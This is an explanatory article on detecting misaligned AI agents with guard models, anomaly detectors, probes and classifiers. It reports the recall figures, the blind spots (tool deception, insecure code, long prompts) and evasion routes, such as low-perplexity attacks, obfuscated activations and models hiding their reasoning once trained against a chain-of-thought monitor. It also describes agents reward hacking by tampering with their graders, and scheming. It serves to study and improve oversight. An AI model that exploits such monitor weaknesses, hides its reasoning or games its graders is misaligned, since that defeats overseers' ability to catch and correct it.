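That distance is the second detector in MOOD. When a guard model reads a conversation, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, from which it computes its verdict. Feng and colleagues recorded these numbers at the final token of each safe training conversation and fitted a multivariate Gaussian to them, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. The curve has a mean, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations x, the score as Ren and colleagues define it is

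D(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the distance depend on how much conversations normally vary in each direction. Suppose each conversation were described by only two uncorrelated numbers, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. A conversation 10 units from the mean in the first number would get a distance of 10²/100 = 1, which is unremarkable. A conversation 10 units from the mean in the second would get 10²/1 = 100.

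The method came to language models through work on recognising requests that a chatbot was not built to handle. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, found that it beat the alternatives on all their datasets but tended to miss unfamiliar requests that were close in meaning to familiar ones. For example, a system that could send text messages accepted "read my friend's text message" as a familiar request. A guard could similarly miss a harmful action that closely resembles a routine one.

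### One threshold and one combined score

Guard models and anomaly detectors both produce a score S(x) for each conversation x. To compare them fairly, Feng and colleagues gave each monitor a threshold t that exactly 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed:

P(S(x) > t) = 0.01

The test set has 2,160 of these conversations, so about 22 of them determine the threshold, which then applies to every kind of failure.

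Adding the two kinds of score together takes some care, because Mahalanobis distances in MOOD typically run from 50 to 100 while the guard's scores are much smaller. The researchers used a weighted sum:

S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, with the false positive rate held at 1%. This gives the anomaly detector as much influence as possible without making the guard miss more of those conversations. They did not use unseen failures to choose λ, which matters because a developer wouldn't have any. When they used both anomaly detectors, they first put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them.

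The monitor adds the guard score to the distance weighted by λ, so a guard that is confidently wrong can cancel out a high anomaly score. This differs from how Feng and colleagues present the idea, which is to flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. For example, with a λ of 0.05 and a threshold of 2, a conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 130 gets −3 + 6.5 = 3.5, and the monitor flags it. If the guard is more confident that the same conversation is safe and gives it −6, the total is 0.5 and the conversation passes.

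### What the monitors caught

The main results come from the Gemma 2 guard with nine billion parameters. The table gives the recall on each kind of failure:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
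| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average, all eight sets | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, so they overstate how well every monitor caught unforeseen failures. The last row, calculated from the other rows, excludes those conversations. In that row, the guard caught a little under a third of the unforeseen failures, and the two detectors together added about eight percentage points.

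More than two fifths of that gain comes from jailbreaks, the only test set that involves misuse. Detection of the failures most like an agent's misbehaviour hardly improved. The guard alone flagged deception about failed tools and insecure code less often than it flagged familiar safe chat (1%). It had been trained on conversations in which the harm is visible in the text, but a false report about a playlist looks like a helpful reply. Chat guards fail on agent records in a similar way, although the researchers had excluded these failures from the training data for MOOD's guards.

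The set-up with the best average is also not the best one for agents. Mahalanobis distance alone raised recall on hidden tool calls to 8.5%, but adding perplexity lowered it to 2.2%, below the guard alone. This is probably because much of a tool conversation is boilerplate that a language model predicts easily, which makes the conversation look more ordinary. Perplexity would be a poor addition for a company that mainly worries about how its agents use their tools.

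To see why Mahalanobis distance helped with some failures more than others, the researchers plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard in a few dimensions. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay along it, so they did not look anomalous and their detection improved less. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from the line and showed the largest relative gains, but from recall near zero. Recall on insecure code rose only from 0.0% to 3.2%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard's activations can lose distinctions it was not trained to make, which would explain why conversations that look very different to a person end up close together.

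The gains also depend on which of the guard's activations the detector uses. Using those at the last token gave a published average of 44.8%, while averaging over all tokens gave 39.3%, barely better than the guard alone. The researchers made this comparison on the test failures themselves, so part of the benefit may come from picking the version that happened to suit those failures.

A stricter threshold removes much of the benefit of adding the detectors. When Feng and colleagues allowed 2% false positives, adding both detectors raised the guard's published average from 44.1% to 50.2%. When they allowed only 0.5%, it rose from 33.7% to 35.5%. Rare failures call for false positive rates far below 0.5%, and these results give little reason to expect the detectors to help there.

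Two other approaches did worse. In the first, the researchers trained five guards and used the highest of their scores, hoping the scores would differ on unfamiliar cases, but all five tended to make the same mistakes. In the second, they gave a general model written principles and had it rate how well each conversation complied. The model rated some ordinary safe conversations very low, which forced the threshold to an extreme, and its published average was only 18.2%. It still had the highest recall of any method on hidden tool calls, at 14.7%.

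Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, had already found anomaly detectors unreliable in a different setting. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another. They fitted detectors to the models' internal state on easy, correctly answered questions and tested them on harder ones with new names. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. With a Llama model, average scores on all non-arithmetic tasks were below 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, and many were close to chance. Detection had looked easier on most tasks when each group had only one name, apparently because the detectors were picking up the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

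### Larger guards and more varied training data

Larger guards did better on average. For guards without detectors, the published average rose from 29.5% to 38.8% to 40.4% across the three Gemma sizes, and from 29.3% to 32.0% to 36.0% across the Qwen sizes. But size made almost no difference on the hardest failures. All six guards had 0.0% recall on insecure code, and each caught less than 1% of the deception about failed tools.

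Feng and colleagues conclude that a small guard with anomaly detection can match or beat a guard 20 times larger without it. Their Qwen results narrowly support this, as the guard with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7% with both detectors, against 36.0% for the plain guard with 32 billion. The conclusion doesn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest guard with both detectors reached 34.8% and the largest guard alone reached 40.4%. The researchers suspect that their largest Gemma model was poorly trained, because they used the same settings for every size. If so, better training would presumably widen its lead over the small one. Adding the detectors is still reasonable in practice, because they need little compute compared with a guard many times the size.

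A commercial guard model has seen many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and perhaps a guard that knows enough of them begins to recognise new ones. To test this, the researchers added some of the held-out failures to the training data. First they trained guards that each learned one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any guard that had not trained on that kind of failure flagged it. Then they trained a single guard on all the other six. If variety has a benefit beyond the resemblance between particular failures, the single guard should win. These are the results for the nine-billion Gemma guard:

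| Unseen failure | Original guard | Any of six guards with one extra failure each | One guard with all six extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
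| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The single guard clearly outperformed the group on scheming and hidden tool calls, but elsewhere did about as well or worse. Results for other models were less encouraging. The largest Qwen guard caught 27.6% of the deception about failed tools after training on hidden tool calls alone, but 7.3% after training on all six other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

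The experiment may understate what varied data can do. Each guard in the group had its own 1% of false positives, so six together could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single guard was held to 1%. More importantly, the single guard's average recall over the seven failures was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both anomaly detectors. Some of this gain comes from examples of one failure helping the guard detect similar ones, especially the two kinds of tool deception. But developers also have examples of related failures in practice, and on these figures collecting them improved recall more than adding anomaly detectors. The researchers did not add detectors to the better-trained guards, so it is unclear how much detectors would still help.

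### Harmless Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. To see what happens with unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

The guard alone flagged none of the 500 conversations. With Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 492 (98.4%), whereas the same monitor had caught 1.8% of the insecure code. Its score depended on how far a conversation was from its training data, and a joke in Swahili was much farther from that data than insecure code in an English conversation.

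Even a small amount of such traffic would raise the false positive rate far above its original level. If 5% of a company's conversations were harmless but as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the monitor would flag almost 6% of all its harmless traffic.

Other detectors raised fewer false alarms. Perplexity flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and still provided more than half of the improvement on unseen failures. In another version, the researchers asked a general model how certain it was about its own judgement and added its uncertainty to the guard's score. This raised the published average only slightly, from 38.8% to 41.2%, but it added almost no false alarms in this one test, flagging 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

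Mahalanobis distance has particular trouble with a mixture of languages because it treats all normal data as a single cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) identifies this as the method's main drawback for text generation systems, where normal data can form several clusters. If a detector is fitted to English conversations, Swahili falls outside its cluster.

### What adding to the baseline costs

After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines "normal" for the Mahalanobis detector, the detector flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test conversations instead of 98.4%. Its average recall stayed at 44.8%. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

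But the detector learned only that Swahili is normal, so a harmful conversation in Swahili would now look more normal too. The unchanged recall was measured on the original test sets, and MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the result doesn't show how many of them the monitor would miss after the repair.

The guard model would then have to catch them mostly by itself. Its perfect record on harmless Swahili doesn't show that it understands the language, because a guard that understood no Swahili and passed everything would have the same record. Other guards have done badly in Swahili. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including Swahili. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1% or less, and random guessing on a balanced set would give about 50%. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable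 Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard agreed with human reviewers on all 50 Korean cases but only 70% of the Swahili ones. The reviewers worked from Korean translations, which may account for some of the disagreement.

The same problem is more serious with tools. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with an assistant that lies about a failed call. Every call in the guard's training data succeeds, so the error message makes the conversation unfamiliar and the detector flags it. An honest assistant that reported the same error would presumably set off the detector too. Tools fail often, so an operator would soon add some honest reports of errors to the baseline to reduce these alerts. An error message would then no longer be unusual, and the lie that follows it might differ from an honest report by only a few words. MOOD has no honest replies to failed calls, so it is impossible to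 tell how much of the small recall on this failure came from the lie and how much from the error message.

Someone also has to check that the new samples are harmless. Checking 20 Swahili conversations takes one Swahili speaker perhaps an hour, but checking an agent's tool records could mean reconstructing what the user had authorised. If a reviewer passes a few bad records by mistake, the detector will treat similar behaviour as normal.

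### Failures that nobody optimised against the monitors

The failures in MOOD are new to the monitors, but none were designed to evade them. Feng and colleagues collected or created conversations that show each kind of failure. They did not train a model to lower its monitor scores or keep only the conversations that got past the guard. In the scheming set, the assistant writes its plan where the guard can read it, yet the guard alone missed more than 60% of cases. The jailbreaks come closest to an exception, but they were designed to get past a chatbot's refusals, not these monitors. The recall figures therefore apply only to a model that misbehaves without taking the monitor into account.

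Attackers can optimise against a perplexity detector. Some automated attacks add strings of gibberish to a prompt, which a perplexity filter catches easily. But in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, attacks that were also optimised slightly for low perplexity almost always got past a filter that scored the whole text, though they got past one that scored short stretches less often. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal state as vulnerable to obfuscation too, and proposes checking instead how well trusted examples explain the model's output. The perplexity detector responds to gushing vocabulary, so a sycophantic model might evade it just by agreeing with the user's false beliefs in plainer words.

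## Retraining classifiers to recognise misaligned behaviour

If a classifier fails on agents, some of the work behind it may still be reusable. Its developers have a method for producing labelled examples, and often an efficient way to run the classifier on all their traffic. They could use both to detect misaligned behaviour if someone can supply the right labels, which is probably the hardest step.

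### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, which here means a list of plain-English rules about what content is allowed. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Listing allowed topics keeps the classifier from blocking too many harmless questions.

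A language model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests then writes questions and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some as jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Each example gets its label from the rule that produced it, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as the main model writes it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

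When 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first version for prizes of up to $15,000, none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version blocked more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing power needed.

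Sharma and colleagues write that developers can adapt the method to new threats, including misalignment, by updating the constitution. They did not test this, but *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tried something similar, using synthetic examples to build monitors for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own. The monitors detected scheming without learning from any real examples. The best one did about as well as a comparison monitor that scored 0.81 at ranking bad runs above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect.

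Further optimisation stopped helping at about the same level for two different methods of generating the data. The paper suggests that the synthetic examples may be too narrow, or that there is a limit to what a prompted model can detect from an agent's visible behaviour. The similar ceilings are some evidence for a limit on detection, though the two synthetic datasets could also share a flaw. The monitors often accepted a plausible technical reason for a harmful action, a mistake human reviewers might also make.

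### Cheaper classifiers that reuse the model's own computation

Agents produce a great deal of text, and a separate classifier has to process all of it again. In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that avoid most of this repeated computation by using activations the main model has already computed (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

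The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For token number t, with activations hₜ, the score is

sₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Someone then has to combine the scores of thousands of tokens. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row are about a weapon and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.05. The average is only about 0.06. Cunningham and colleagues got better results from a moving average that gives half its weight to the latest token:

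Eₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · Eₜ₋₁

The classifier takes the highest value this average reaches. In the example, it rises from 0.05 to 0.85 within four tokens of the start of the harmful passage, however long the prompt is.

The researchers also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier and sharing all the earlier layers. This table compares the methods with separate, smaller classifiers:

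| Classifier | Extra computation (% of main model) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the prompt | 0.1 | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1 | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, after an added question about harm | 3 | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | Slightly better than a separate model costing 25% |

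The compute estimates for the moving-average probe, the plain average and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

A cheap classifier can also act as a filter for an expensive one. If the first stage passes on a fraction f of harmless prompts, then

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

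If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and passes 5% of prompts to a second stage as large as the main model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's compute. In the tests, such pairs reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

All these tests concerned harmful content. The researchers trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The classifiers read only the prompt. If a user asks an agent to compare hotels and it books one, the prompt is harmless, so these classifiers would have nothing to detect. The savings should carry over to a probe that reads the agent's own output, but the detection results are little evidence of whether that probe would work.

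### Probes in production

Anthropic's next version reads the reply together with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had found ways to make a harmful reply look innocent to a classifier that read only the reply. Reading both together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. Context therefore matters even for detecting harmful content, though the classifier needs only the conversation, not a record of what the user authorised.

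The new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a linear probe in front of it. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. During a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything. Testers found one serious weakness in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

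A flag rate of 0.05% is far below the false positive rates of most monitors tested on agents, but it still means 500 flags per million exchanges. If ten of the million exchanges were bad, at most 2% of the flags could be correct. This is tolerable for misuse, because a false alarm means one refused answer for the user and nobody has to investigate, but someone ought to investigate an alarm about the model itself. The low rate also depends on the subject. Very few users ask anything resembling a question about making weapons, whereas a classifier for unauthorised actions would have to assess nearly everything an agent does.

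Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was detecting attacks in long prompts. One existing design, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks inside very long prompts. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of those in very long prompts.

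Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. A new design solved most of it without such training. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Agents' records are also long, and the bad step is often surrounded by routine work, so this may be the most useful of Google's findings for monitoring agents.

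The new probe did worse on attacks spread over several turns, missing 26%, and on attacks that another model had reworded as part of a story, missing 42%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They got their lowest error rates by sending the small share of prompts where the probe was uncertain to a full language model, although the margins of error were wide.

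Google's probes also read only what the user writes. Kramár and colleagues name the model's output as a direction for future work.

### Probes on a model's reasoning

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested probes on activations from a model's chain of thought. The study gave harmful questions to open reasoning models whose extra training in mathematics and science had made them less likely to refuse. Each monitor then predicted from the reasoning whether the model would refuse or answer. The reasoning text was often misleading. In one case the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave instructions anyway.

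In the main test, on a seven-billion-parameter model, the probe had an F1 of 0.69. GPT-4.1 nano, a small general model that read the text, and a classifier trained to recognise harmful writing both scored 0.52. On a smaller test of 60 cases, a probe trained on only 100 examples beat the full GPT-4.1 and a group of graduate students. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The probe also made fairly reliable predictions after about half of the reasoning, early enough to stop the model before it answered.

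The probe's advantage is less consistent than these figures suggest. F1 depends on each monitor's threshold, and the researchers counted refusals as the cases to detect. They also published a measure that covers all thresholds. On that measure, the probe was clearly ahead of the best text classifier for only two of the five models, about level for two, and behind for one.

In this study, "misaligned" means that the model complied with a harmful request, so the probe is still being tested on misuse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one kind of behaviour and suggest testing others, such as power-seeking. The probe may not do as well on those. Developers train models extensively to refuse harmful requests, which probably leaves a strong trace in the activations. It is less clear that an agent's activations distinguish a payment the user approved from one the user did not.

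### A monitor made partly from the model it watches

A separate classifier interprets the text independently, whereas a probe has only a list of weights, and everything it measures comes from the model it monitors. A retrained final layer also depends on the monitored model, because all the layers before it belong to that model.

A classifier that reads a model's activations may help when the model misbehaves on purpose. The activations might reflect that an action is forbidden even when the model's text gives no hint of it, and Chan and colleagues' results are weak evidence that activations can contain information missing from the text. Reading activations helps much less with honest mistakes. If an agent running a power grid has no information that a line needs maintenance, its activations contain no sign of the danger. A separate monitor with access to the maintenance schedule could catch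 the error.

The dependence is a bigger problem with an untrusted model, because anything that changes the model can also change the monitor. After the model is trained further, the probe may no longer detect the same behaviour, so the developer has to test it again and perhaps retrain it. Penalising the model for high probe scores could also teach it to change its activations instead of its behaviour. An outside attacker could exploit the same dependence, since a prompt that confuses the main model also changes the activations the probe reads. Partly for this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust under direct attack than separate classifiers. The attacks in their test set came from people who had been attacking other models and knew nothing about the probes.

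Combining a probe with a separate classifier reduces the risk. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that averaging the probe's scores with a separate classifier's let the fewest attacks through. But in the production system, the separate classifier reads only the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe passes on, so it can't catch a bad exchange that the probe scores low. An operator could guard against this by also sending the separate classifier a random sample of the other exchanges.

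### Training on one kind of harm to detect another

A classifier can also be a starting point for training on a new task. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) asked whether learning to recognise harmful users makes a model better at recognising harmful agents. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models to read a set of criteria and a transcript and answer 1 or 0. The training data included about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack.

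The test used records of agents doing computing tasks. In some, the agent also did something dangerous that the user had not requested. Training on cyberattack conversations produced 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on agent records. Conversations about chemical weapons helped less.

This result is much better than the chat guards' on HINTBench, where most of them flagged hardly any risky runs. The difference is probably partly due to the prompts. Martin and Roger told their models to compare what the user requested with what the agent did and reported, while the guards on HINTBench used their developers' prompts. The test cases may also have been easier, because an entirely separate task is more conspicuous than a hotel booking that goes one step too far. The two studies also measured different things. Martin and Roger's score shows how well a model ranks bad runs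 above harmless ones, but a model can rank them well and still raise too many false alarms at any threshold an operator could use in practice.

The conversations were still useful when the researchers had some agent records to train on, and adding more conversations kept improving the results even when they outnumbered the agent records 14 to 1. Examples of misbehaving agents are scarce while harmful requests are plentiful, so a company's large misuse dataset is valuable even if the classifier it built from that dataset is useless on agents. Feng and colleagues found something similar when they trained their guards on more kinds of failure.

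The training also improved skills that Martin and Roger had not targeted. The smallest model had practised only single-token answers, but its score when it reasoned before answering rose from 0.84 before training to 0.94 after. When the model summarised an agent's run, it mentioned dangerous actions about as often as before but more often described them as suspicious. This is useful for a monitoring system in which people read summaries instead of full records.

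Martin and Roger found two ways the training goes wrong. In the first, which they call overflowing, a model trained with a prompt that covered only cyberattacks also began to flag chemical weapons and misinformation. In the second, sticking, the model continues with its old task after the prompt changes. When they asked a trained model whether the user was French, it answered yes for the harmful conversations it had learned to flag, though it had answered correctly before the training.

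In both cases the model had learned a rule from the examples and no longer followed the prompt closely enough. This could cause trouble for a company that reuses a misuse classifier on its own traffic. If the company changes the question from "Is this user planning an attack?" to "Has the agent exceeded its permissions?", the classifier might keep answering the first. It would then flag an agent helping with authorised security testing and pass one that quietly gave itself administrator rights.

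Training the model afterwards on a wide range of ordinary instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The order matters because classification supplies so few of the training tokens. Martin and Roger had 3,000 classification examples with one answer token each, and 200,000 ordinary examples averaging 4,000 tokens. When they shuffled the two together, the 3,000 classification tokens had too little influence among 800 million others. Training on classification first preserved the benefit, and so did multiplying the weight of the classification examples by 125.

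The study covers few tasks and mostly one family of models, and the question about French users was deliberately far removed from the training. It is still good evidence that misuse data can help train monitors for agents, provided the developer tests the finished monitor with the prompt it will use in deployment.

### Why intent is hard to label

Martin and Roger could score their monitors because the agent records were labelled by researchers who had set up the runs and knew which ones contained an extra task. A company reviewing its own agents' records has no such labels, and has to decide what counts as misaligned before it can create them.

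In 2025, the control team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a "misalignment classifier" to detect transcripts in which an agent attempts an action despite knowing that the action violates its developer's written rules. The team used "knowing" as shorthand for a more complicated prediction of how the agent will behave in future.

A transcript does not always reveal an agent's intent. Two agents might write the same code with the same security hole, one because it copied an outdated example and the other because it wanted a way into the system. Unless their recorded reasoning reveals the difference, the two transcripts could be identical. A classifier that reads only the transcript would then have to give both the same label, and would be wrong about one of them. The same problem arises when an agent fails a test of its abilities, since it may have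 tried its best or failed on purpose.

This is a harder problem than missing permissions, which the operator can supply. An agent's intention may not be recorded anywhere.

Some cases are still clear. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, has found agents tampering with the code that scores their work instead of improving their solutions. The agents could say afterwards that this was against the rules. The UK team considers the concept useful for such cases, as long as nobody relies on it too heavily in borderline ones.

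If a monitor is meant to prevent a specific harm, such as the theft of a file, adversarial testers can search for runs in which the file gets out and the monitor raises no alarm, both of which are easy to check. If the monitor is meant to recognise intent, only human judgement can establish whether a run was misaligned. The harder testers search for runs the classifier misses, the more they find runs that people cannot classify either, so a missed case no longer proves that the classifier failed.

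The same difficulty affects Anthropic's data generation method. A developer can safely label generated weapons instructions according to the rule used to produce them. But if a researcher tells a model to act out a hidden goal, the label reflects the researcher's instruction, and an honest agent might have produced a very similar transcript. A developer can avoid part of the problem by labelling actions instead of motives, for example "the agent changed an access rule that nobody asked it to change". A reviewer can check this label against the request, but it also covers honest mistakes.

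### Choosing a threshold without labels

The UK team prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to act as its classifier. The model assessed whether a transcript violated the rules and whether any violation was likely to be intentional, and gave a score from 1 to 100. The team did little to refine the prompt and presented the results as a demonstration of how to evaluate such a classifier.

The team set a fixed flag rate, which is the share of all ordinary runs that the classifier flags, whether harmless or not. To set a false positive rate, it would have had to know which ordinary runs were harmless. A company can set a flag rate on live data without labels. It raises the threshold until the classifier flags one run in 1,000, then has people read every flagged run.

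The team had no live data yet, so it assembled about 3,000 transcripts as a substitute. About 2,000 were conversations between ordinary people and a chatbot, 471 were runs in which an agent did only its assigned task, and 526 came from a METR dataset. The METR transcripts included 26 examples of misbehaviour, all reward hacking. At a flag rate of 0.1%, the classifier could flag only three of the 3,000 transcripts.

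Three flags in 3,000 are very few for setting a threshold, because the true flag rate on similar data could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The team also noted that moving the threshold by one point could change the flag rate considerably.

The team then read the flagged transcripts at this threshold and at a looser one:

| Flag rate | Transcripts reviewed | Truly misaligned | False alarms | Ambiguous |
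|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 25 | 6 | 5 | 14 |

At the 1% rate, precision was between 24% and 80%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous cases. All six confirmed cases came from METR's data. In the five false alarms, the classifier probably applied the rules too strictly. For example, it flagged a model that avoided a dangerous question instead of openly refusing it. The ambiguous cases were mostly jailbreaks of the chatbot, code that could be used for good or harm, and made-up answers to METR's tasks.

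The people who had defined the category therefore could not settle more than half of the flags. A better classifier would not fix this, because the reviewers had no correct answer to compare its output with. The annotators in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* also often disagreed about whether an agent had acted deliberately.

### Recall from 0% to 85%

Recall is harder to measure than precision because, at a flag rate of 0.1%, the missed cases are scattered among the 99.9% of transcripts that nobody reads. The team therefore collected transcripts already labelled as misaligned and counted how many the classifier flagged.

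No source of such transcripts is ideal. Real incidents are the most convincing, but the collection contains only those somebody noticed. Researchers can put a model in an artificial situation designed to elicit misbehaviour, though it might act differently in normal use. For rare kinds of misbehaviour, the team had to produce synthetic transcripts, which depend on its guesses about what a misaligned agent would do.

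At the 0.1% flag rate, recall ranged from 0% to 85% depending on the test set. It was low for several important kinds of misbehaviour, including code sabotage in settings where the damage could be serious. An average across the test sets would mean very little, because it would mostly reflect how many transcripts of each kind the team happened to produce.

On METR's real examples of reward hacking, recall was 7%. This sounds like a very poor classifier, but the flag rate accounts for much of it. When a classifier may flag only a fixed share of runs,

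recall ≤ flag rate / share of runs that are bad

In the team's mixture, 26 of about 3,000 transcripts (roughly 0.9%) contained reward hacking. At a flag rate of 0.1%, even a classifier that ranked them perfectly could catch at most three of the 26, or 12%. The 7% recall is therefore low partly because the mixture contained far more reward hacking than the classifier could flag. If misbehaviour is this common, an operator should raise the flag rate and pay for more reviewers. If misbehaviour is very rare, the limit would hardly matter, and low recall would mean that the classifier ranked transcripts poorly.

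The limit doesn't explain the low recall on sabotage in the same way, because the ordinary mixture contained no known sabotage. A more lenient threshold would presumably catch more sabotage but also produce more false and ambiguous flags.

### The case for deploying it anyway

Even so, the UK team argues that companies should run such classifiers on their internal agents. Its first reason is that real examples of misaligned behaviour would show how agents misbehave in ordinary work and help make future tests more realistic. Most of what researchers know about such behaviour comes from artificial scenarios.

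The team's other reason is that running a misalignment classifier gives a company practice for building a monitor that can block an agent's actions. Both require the company to pay for computing, protect sensitive transcripts and organise people to review flags. The blocking monitor can have a more precise target, which testers can attack properly.

The team cautions that a company would not know what its classifier had missed, and that today's misbehaviour may have different causes from that of future models. Without a rigorous adversarial test, the classifier could provide little support for an argument that a model is safe to use.

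A company can still deploy a classifier with these limits, as long as it treats confirmed cases as examples and not as a measure of how often its agents misbehave. At the 0.1% flag rate, the team confirmed only two of the 26 known cases of misbehaviour in the mixture, so a company that relied on that count would have underestimated the number of cases by a factor of 13.

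## What happens when a model is trained against a monitor of its reasoning

OpenAI already runs the kind of classifier that the UK team recommended. It uses a language model to check the records of its own coding agents, including their chains of thought, for misaligned behaviour. The classifier can catch a great deal as long as the agents write down what they are about to do, and whether they keep doing so depends partly on how OpenAI trains them.

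### The 2025 experiment

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If the grader is a set of software tests, the model can earn the same score by writing a correct program or by tampering with the tests.

In March 2025, OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* compared two monitors for detecting such cheating. One had access only to the model's actions, and the other also had access to its reasoning. Cheating was much easier to detect with the reasoning, because a written plan to fake a test result rules out the innocent explanations that a strange edit to a test file could otherwise have.

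The researchers then lowered the model's reward when the monitor flagged its reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explained in May 2026, citing the company's earlier work, that this kind of training can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning and misbehave anyway. That risk is why OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought.

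### How training defeats an unchanged monitor

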